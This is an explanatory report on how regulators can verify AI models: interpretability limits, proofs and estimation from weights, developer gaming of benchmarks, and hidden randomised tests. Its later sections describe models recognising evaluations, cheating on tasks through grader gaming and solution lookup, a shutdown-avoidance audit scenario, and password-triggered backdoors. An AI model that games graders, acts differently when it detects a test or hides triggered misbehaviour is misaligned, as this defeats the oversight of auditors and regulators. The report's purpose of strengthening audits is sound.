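The disagreement would matter less if one claim were right and careful work could show which. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of interpretability research guarantee a single explanation. They applied an idea from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it.

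XOR is a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The two procedures give the same answer for every input, so an analyst has to look inside a network to tell which one it uses.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its units, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started with two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. To test each match, they changed values inside the network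 and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

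Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put the general argument in terms of probability. Let o stand for everything that anyone observes and z for a hidden cause. A full account of the two has the form:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The observations determine p(o), the probability of each observation, but any choice of q, the probability of each hidden cause given what was observed, fits them equally well. For example, 100 recorded cases of a disease could mean 200 infections of which doctors detected half, or 1,000 of which they detected a tenth. Counting more recorded cases won't show which is right, but testing a random sample of the population would. The paper concludes that accuracy on observed outcomes cannot show that an explanation of something hidden is correct.

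An auditor with white-box access can collect more than outputs, so the argument does not make explanation hopeless. But the XOR experiments included interventions inside the network, and thousands of explanations still passed. Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more component.

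A regulator may not need to choose between competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but predict the same results. One could likewise accept any explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it. When the evidence leaves a range of possible values, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified throughout the range. If every explanation that fits the evidence on a model's refusals implies that it will also refuse in a rare language, the regulator can rely on that prediction without knowing which explanation is right. If the predictions differ, the auditor should test the model in that language.

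Two peer-reviewed papers gave incompatible explanations of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the possible reorderings of five objects. A third paper later showed that each was partly right. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which calls for a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Over time, these would become guidelines for auditors, such as running each method on a randomised model to see whether it still produces an "explanation", and reporting results on all the data, not only favourable examples. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. A public record would help regulators find out whether a method had failed elsewhere, but developers could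 also use it to learn which checks their explanations will face.

### Better scores without better explanations

Some scores for explanations are easy to raise once a developer knows how they work. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, studied tools that explain a text classifier's decision by highlighting the words that mattered most. Two common scores test the highlighting by deleting words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. If a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the score is 0.3. Sufficiency compares the classifier's confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text.

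The weakness is that a review with words missing does not look like a normal review. Hsia and colleagues trained a small program to recognise whether an input was a full review, only the highlighted words, or only the rest. The program passed full reviews to the classifier as usual. If the highlighted words were missing, it returned zero confidence in the original answer, which raises the score in the example from 0.3 to the maximum of 0.7. If the input was only the highlighted words, it returned complete confidence.

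On a set of film reviews, the wrapper raised one method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's answers on full reviews or the highlighted words. The score for highlighting words at random, which should explain nothing, rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without the wrapper.

A regulator that could read the developer's code would probably notice such a wrapper. The same trick would be harder to find if a model learned it during training, because it would then be somewhere in the weights. Replacing the score may not help much. EVAL-X, another set of scores, relies on a separate model trained on incomplete texts. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues found two simple codes of this sort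 that got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

The problem also affects circuits. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two of the four measures of success in Mahale's study, and more than half of the study's claims came from comprehensiveness. A developer could therefore file a circuit with an excellent score from a standard method, and the regulator would still not know whether the explanation was good.

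### Proving how accurate a model is

A mathematical proof does not have this weakness, because a regulator can publish the rules for checking it without helping a developer prove something false. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small models to prove that the models were accurate. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer and, going by its dimensions, about 8,300 weights.

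There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every one and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. It also requires no understanding of the model. This method would be impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

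A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so the researchers needed to know how the model works. They found that it attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also used the network's structure to prove that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on related sequences with four. A program then had to check only the simpler sequences. This took about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than before, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%.

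The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the researchers had to assume the worst about whatever they did not check exactly. If the explained part of a model favours the right answer by 5 points and the unexplained part can shift the result by at most 3, the answer is certain to be right. If the unexplained part could shift the result by 6, the program has to count that input as a failure, even if the model gets it right.

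Even shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and gave weaker guarantees. One took about two million operations and guaranteed 70.2%. Without a technique for combining two sources of error more carefully, the same proof guaranteed only 34.9%, and some other versions guaranteed almost nothing. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, the shorter ones tended to leave less of the model's behaviour unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were usually stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely.

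The length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees can therefore be used to grade the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the claim that every part of the model matters. Under this method, a developer that made that claim would have to run the model on every input, and the length of its proof would show that it had explained nothing.

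In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two conflicting accounts of group networks and tested explanations with a verifier, a program that takes a model and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They required that this minimum never exceed the model's true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation therefore produces a low guarantee but not a wrong one, so a regulator doesn't have to trust the developer. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. With their own, the verifier ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models.

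That modest gain on a tiny problem took considerable expertise in group theory. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for another simple task, adding numbers as on a clock face. It explains a type of layer that earlier studies of the task had not explained and that Gross and colleagues had left out of their models. All of these tasks, unlike ordinary conversation, have exact mathematical descriptions.

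The main obstacle to checking explanations of larger models is that the allowances made for small errors add up. Part of the calculation in Gross and colleagues' models multiplies four tables of numbers. The researchers could summarise the final product by its main pattern with little error. When they simplified each table separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, and the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. One remedy they suggest is to estimate what typically happens instead of guaranteeing the worst case.

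### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is pursuing that remedy. It wants to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights, without running the model on a sample of inputs, and to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a method this accurate always exists. ARC is trying to establish it for one kind of network after another.

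Sampling measures common behaviour well but often misses rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Sampling also assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, which is false if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. ARC's estimation methods are meant to avoid this assumption, both for the whole model and for its parts. ARC calls the resulting estimates "mechanistic", although one of its researchers admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word.

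ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. Ideally, it would switch answers exactly where the two numbers are equal. ARC's researchers calculated from the weights that it switches at a slightly different place, and so gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. The measured error rate was almost the same. Estimating that rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

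The most substantial result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a statistical summary of all possible inputs. A program calculates how the summary changes at each layer, then reads off the network's average output at the end. The summary includes averages, the relationships between pairs of units, and further terms, called cumulants, that describe how far the values depart from a bell curve.

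For a network with n units in each layer and a permitted error of ε, the time needed grows as follows:

sampling: n² ÷ ε²

cumulants: n ÷ ε²

The advantage thus increases with the width of the network. The researchers proved this for networks of fixed depth, assuming, among other things, that the required accuracy is high and the units are of a restricted type. In experiments with more ordinary units, four hidden layers and a width of 256, their best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. The methods often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

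The results on rare events matter more for safety. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples would take. For example, with the computation needed for 10,000 samples, it could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

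However, a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training creates structure that these summaries do not capture, and ARC expects its methods to need some form of "advice" about which structure to track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. The methods also break down as random networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, a company that runs research competitions and is holding one with ARC to improve the methods. ARC has promised at least $100,000 in prizes.

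Neither approach is close to working on a frontier model. The largest model in AlgZoo that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed, and they would consider matching sampling on that model a major breakthrough. The proofs cover somewhat larger networks, but only because they have a lower standard, which is to guarantee a minimum accuracy on a simple task. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that a model with trillions of parameters is far beyond anything mathematicians have attempted to explain. He can find out how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems by running it, but cannot predict the rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.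 If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

### What a developer could still choose

Even if these methods worked on large models, a developer could influence the result by choosing what to prove. Gross and colleagues could define success exactly because their model only had to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an exact definition of a harmful reply. A developer might instead prove that its model almost never produces certain phrases, which is a different and much easier standard to meet. Or it might use a second model to judge the replies, but the proof would then cover the second model's ratings, including the wrong ones. ARC's plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which one ARC researcher describes as the most neglected part of the work.

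The choice of inputs matters just as much. Gross and colleagues' guarantees are averages over all sequences, each counted equally. A guarantee of 95.3% allows the model to be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and it doesn't identify them. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave after a secret password, the inputs containing the password could easily be among these allowed errors. A developer could also make its model look safer by choosing inputs that include few dangerous requests. Calculation can't establish which inputs are realistic, so, as ARC acknowledges, someone has to measure how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. The regulator could collect a sample of real requests itself and demand separate guarantees for the kinds that worry it most.

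A developer could also make the weights hard to analyse. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can learn more from reading its code than from running it. In principle, a developer could do this to a neural network. If the regulator required a proof, scrambling would hurt only the developer, which would have to prove a useful guarantee without any visible structure to base it on. An estimate is more vulnerable because it could miss a hidden dangerous mechanism. ARC's answer is to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anyone can disguise it. A regulator relying on such estimates would therefore have to arrange access before training began.

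## How developers come to fit models to tests they know

A regulator loses little by publishing the rules for checking a proof, but publishing the questions on a test can make the test useless. Suppose an auditor plans to send a model 500 dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. The developer could end up with a misleading pass in four ways. The auditor's requests could get into the model's training data, which is called contamination. The developer could train the model on the same kind of request without having seen the auditor's, which is called training on the test task. It could test 20 versions of the model and report only the best score. Or it could find out which faults the auditor will look for and fix only those.

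All four can happen without any intention to cheat, and secrecy prevents only some of them:

| Route | How it can happen innocently | Would hiding the items stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The developer collects web pages for training, and some contain test items | Yes, as long as the items stay hidden |
| Training on the test task | The developer trains the model on whatever it expects people to ask | No, because knowing the kind of task is enough |
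| Reporting the best of many attempts | The developer tries several versions and releases the one that did best | No, because luck affects scores on unseen items too |
| Cleaning up only what the auditor looks at | Staff fix the faults that people report | Only if the developer cannot work out where the auditor is looking |

### Contamination and training on the test task

Contamination raises a score more when more items leak. Suppose a test has 500 dangerous requests, and the model refuses 80% of those it has never seen. If 100 requests leak and the model learns to refuse all of them, its score rises from 80% to (100 + 0.8 × 400) ÷ 500 = 84%. An auditor who knows which items leaked can leave them out, and the score will fall back to about 80%.

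When developers train a model on the kind of task a test uses, rather than on the test's own questions, there are no leaked questions to remove. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the effect of such training with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the total. They tested these versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions like those on the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a rival model, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

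LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not show that scores on the Arena itself would rise as much. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that a developer can more than double a score by preparing for one kind of question, without making the model much better at anything else.

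The Arena's questions are always new, but the site gives developers data they can train on. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question that Arena users ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

If a developer submits the same model several times, the scores will differ by chance, and the best of them will probably be too high. For scores that vary in the usual bell-curve pattern:

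expected best score = true score + c × standard error

The value of c is about 1.5 for 10 attempts and 2.2 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, the best score among 10 identical submissions would be about 15 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues looked for this on the Arena, using records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure how much testing several versions helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere,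 which had models on the leaderboard.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is only noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The two sides also disagree about the size of that benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

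Much of this disagreement is about why the versions' scores differ. If they differ by luck, new votes will correct the winner's score. If some versions are better at pleasing Arena voters, the winner deserves its score. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. It also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

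A regulator can remedy this by keeping track of the attempts. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. An auditor could similarly let the developer choose its model first, then base the result on a new test. Staufer and colleagues warn that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if someone reports it selectively.

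Meta's Llama 4 entry also differed from the model the public could download. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Meta responded that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", and The Decoder reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. An auditor can prevent this by checking that the tested model is the one on offer. Brundage and colleagues include this check in their second level of assurance.

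### Cleaning up only what the auditor looks at

In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram and searched for them in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. In December 2025, Reuters used internal company documents to describe Meta's response, in an article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, a memo recorded that they had found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days.

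According to the documents, Meta aimed to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the rule Meta had feared, which would have made it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta then used the method in other countries. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance magazine that carried the same report, quotes a document about a keyword list "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

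Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said the company had removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the search results, and that users' reports of scams had halved in a year. Each deletion was an improvement, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of what users saw. If a platform has 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulator's searches find 500, deleting those 500 makes the problem seem to disappear while reducing it by only 5%.

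*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the case to show how easily a company can influence an audit when it can see the auditor's queries. The case did not involve answer manipulation, because the deleted advertisements disappeared for ordinary users too. Searches that Meta could neither see nor guess would have given the regulators a better picture.

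Volkswagen deliberately fitted its diesel cars to an emissions test it knew. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers found that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell, so they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test from its published driving pattern. The cars met the limits during the test and emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

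Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the software, which the official test had missed, by measuring emissions on the road, and they published the discrepancy in March 2014. Volkswagen at first denied using such software and admitted it in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The Environmental Protection Agency then added checks for cheating software to its tests, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and a settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with portable equipment. Keeping the test's driving pattern secret might not have prevented the cheating, since the engineers later gave the cars a second way to recognise the laboratory.

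### When gaming pays

A company that thinks only about money will game a test when

saving > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer can spend $30 million making its model refuse dangerous requests reliably, or $10 million fitting it to the auditor's requests. Gaming the audit saves $20 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $100 million, the expected penalty is $10 million, so gaming is profitable. The regulator can make it unprofitable by raising the chance of detection above 20% or the penalty above $200 million. It could also reduce the saving, for example by funding research that makes reliable refusal cheaper to achieve.

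Meta's documents contain a real comparison of this kind. According to one from November 2024, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. Another lists expected penalties of up to $1 billion. On those figures, giving up the revenue would not have been worthwhile even if detection were certain. Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view" and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

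Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Carrier Management reports that Meta's staff expected the fines to exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

Large penalties don't always deter cheating. Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost it about $21 billion, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times. The scheme made financial sense only if the company thought it was very unlikely to be caught, and perhaps nobody did the calculation. Penalties also can't directly deter contamination that a developer doesn't know about, although they can give developers a reason to check their training data.

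### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Hiding the test items from the developer does not prevent it, because the model still has to read them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

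The scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. All the judging models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other models, so the choice of real conversations can change the ranking. The wording of the questions also affects the scores, since a set that works well on one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08. An earlier benchmark found scores of up to 0.83, but it used different transcripts, so the two results don't establish a trend. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

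The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning a test made little difference to what models did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

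Counting the remarks is also an unreliable way to measure awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few in its tests but says that models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put that awareness into words. Anthropic also reported that another model, Sonnet 5, made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models.

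Some evaluators have responded by declining to draw conclusions. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it chose not to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios. Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model's alignment for a similar reason.

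### Making audits more realistic

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by inventing situations for them. Petri normally makes up the instructions, tools and code that the audited model sees, and a capable model may detect that they are artificial. The researchers gave Petri real ones instead. They then showed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of one audit and one real programming session, and asked which session in each pair was the test.

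The judge mistook the audit for the real session in 4.6% of pairs before the change and 32.8% after it. Random guessing would have given about 50%. But the audited model, also Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the programming tasks about as often as before. Perhaps its suspicions had never affected its behaviour, or perhaps the audits were still not realistic enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are in an audit or a real session.

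Real materials helped much less when the situation was implausible. In one audit, the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The judge almost never mistook this scenario for real use. Rewriting it in more detail raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also more suspicious of real conversations when they involved harmful requests. Regulators most want to know how models behave in rare and dangerous situations, but those are the hardest to make look real.

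### Models that cheat during a test

A model can also get a good score by cheating, even if its developer knows nothing about the test. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator set it up. In November 2025 they published the results of a search through CAISI's past test records.

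Hamin and Edelman found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds the answer during the test, for example by looking it up online. This differs from contamination of the training data, which happens before the test. In "grader gaming", a model passes the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. The table gives the share of records in which a model succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman treat these figures as minimums.

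| Test | What it covers | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity puzzles | 0.3% | none listed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known security flaws | none listed | 4.8% |

Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked their access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

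NIST does not consider whether the model meant to cheat or whether it broke an explicit rule. A score that includes solutions that exploit loopholes does not measure the skill in question, and it puts models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage. A model can learn to exploit loopholes from the rewards it receives in training, even if the developer did not intend it. Hiding the test items makes answers harder to look up but does not fix a faulty scoring program. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend that evaluators read the records of each test as well as the scores, close loopholes, and state clearly what the model may do.

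### When preparing for a test brings real improvement

Preparing for a known test is not always gaming. Taiwan told Meta exactly what it would check, and Meta could comply only by verifying its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry credits its stricter rules with reducing investment scams in advertisements by 96%, although it also took other measures, including using its own AI system to scan advertisements. In Meta's tests in places with compulsory verification, scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%. But Carrier Management reports that Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries, so the improvement was limited to the places that required verification.

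LMArena makes a similar argument about AI models, that any substantial rise in an Arena score has to come from a better model. The argument is most convincing when the test resembles what people will use the model for. If users mostly want pleasant and helpful conversation, a developer that trains for Arena votes may well give them a better product. But a regulator would learn little from the same score about how the model handles requests for help with a weapon.

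An auditor can measure how much of an improvement is real by running a new test alongside the known one:

share that carries over = gain on the new test ÷ gain on the known test

Suppose that after months of preparation a model refuses 98% of the published dangerous requests, up from 80%. If its refusals of new dangerous requests rose from 80% to 95%, the share of the improvement that carries over to new requests is 15 ÷ 18, or 0.83, so most of the improvement is real. If they rose only to 82%, the share is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

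The new requests should differ in kind from the published ones, perhaps by being in another language or spread over several messages. Otherwise, training on the test task could raise both scores. The auditor also has to run the new test on the model from before the preparation, so the developer would need to keep a copy of it.

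## Why hidden and randomised tests help, and how they wear out

A new test can show how much of an improvement is real, but only if the developer could not prepare for that test too. A regulator can keep the test secret, but it has to act on the results, and developers learn something about the test each time it does. Researchers have worked out what a secret test can achieve under ideal conditions and how quickly it loses its value.

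### Testing as a game

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, treat testing as a game between an auditor and a developer. The auditor wants a model that does well on every task people need, with common tasks counting for more. The developer wants a high published score. A task is anything that yields a score, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The game has three steps:

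1. The auditor announces how it will choose tasks and how it will calculate the score.
2. The developer, knowing these rules, decides what model to build.
3. The auditor chooses the tasks, perhaps by a random draw, and publishes the score.

Neither the auditor nor the developer knows every task that matters. An auditor might test whether the model refuses dangerous requests in English and French, while the developer knows from its own users that people also make them in Swahili. There may be other tasks that neither has thought of. The developer also doesn't know exactly which tasks the auditor has.

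If the auditor publishes a list that omits Swahili and tests everything on it, work on Swahili doesn't raise the developer's score. It even lowers the score if better refusals in Swahili slightly worsen performance in English. Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every fixed, published list that leaves something out. Under any scoring rule that doesn't give all models the same score, a missing task could be so important that the top-scoring model is not the best one for society. Not every published test does harm, however. Refusals learned in English may carry over to Swahili, in which case the gap hardly matters, but the auditor cannot find that out from its English and French tests.

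Now suppose the auditor keeps its list of tasks secret and announces that it will draw one at random. The developer's best plan is to maximise its average score over the tasks the auditor might draw. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a Swahili test, it will give Swahili a fifth of the weight in its decisions, even if the auditor has no such test. The auditor can therefore get the developer to work on tasks the auditor has never heard of, provided the developer knows about them and suspects the auditor does too.

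How well this works depends on how closely the developer's expectations match what people need:

loss to society ≤ 4B × TV

The loss is the difference in average performance, over all the tasks that matter, between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move for the developer's expectations about the test to match the tasks that matter. Suppose half of all dangerous requests are in English. If the developer expects the auditor to draw English 55% of the time, TV is 0.05 and the loss is at most 0.2B. If it expects English 80% of the time, TV is 0.3 and the formula gives a limit of 1.2B, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed B.

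The guarantee is strongest for a developer that knows what people need and believes the auditor knows it equally well. A developer that found out how little the auditor knew would go back to ignoring Swahili. Truong and colleagues accept that developers' beliefs cannot always be measured. They assume that the developer cares only about its average score, which is not true of a developer that can publish the best of many attempts.

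### How secrecy wears out

A regulator has to test new models year after year. Truong and colleagues therefore also study a repeated game, in which the auditor draws several tasks from the same source in each round and the developer sees which ones they were. The developer starts with expectations that match society's needs exactly, then gradually adjusts them to the auditor's habits. The guarantee weakens as it learns:

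loss to society ≤ 4B × m ÷ (m + F)

Here m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number that exist. With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, the limit rises quickly:

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.08B |
| 5 | 100 | 0.36B |
| 10 | 200 | 0.67B |
| 17 | 340 | 1.01B, so no guarantee |

The guarantee disappears once about 334 tasks have been revealed. A regulator that tested twice a year would reach that number in the ninth year, and one that tested monthly would reach it in under a year and a half.

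These figures are limits, and the real loss could be much smaller. A tighter version of the same proof would replace the 4 with a 2, extending the guarantee until the auditor had revealed 1,000 tasks. However, few developers start with perfect expectations.

The count also depends on how we define a task. If each prompt is a separate task, the supply is practically endless, and revealing 200 prompts uses up almost none of it. But there may be only a few hundred kinds of dangerous request, and a developer that trains on the test task needs to learn only those kinds.

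An auditor can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but its scores then become less precise. As long as the draw is small compared with the auditor's whole stock:

standard error ≈ σ ÷ √k

Here k is the number of tasks drawn, and σ measures how much the model's score varies from task to task. For a model that refuses 80% of dangerous requests, σ is 0.4, so drawing 20 requests gives a standard error of 9 percentage points, and drawing five gives 18. Drawing five per round instead of 20 would extend the guarantee from 16 rounds to 66, but the regulator could hardly tell a model that refuses 80% from one that refuses 95%.

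### Adding what the test has missed

Truong and colleagues propose that the auditor keep learning too. Before each round, it looks for something people need that its tests neglect, and gives that more weight. It might find these gaps through user complaints, by reviewing which languages and subjects the tests cover, or by checking whether the ranking of models changes when it uses different parts of the test. As the test comes to resemble what people need, leaks matter less, because a developer that has learned the test perfectly is working on what people need. New questions of the same kind prevent contamination but don't bring the test any closer to those needs.

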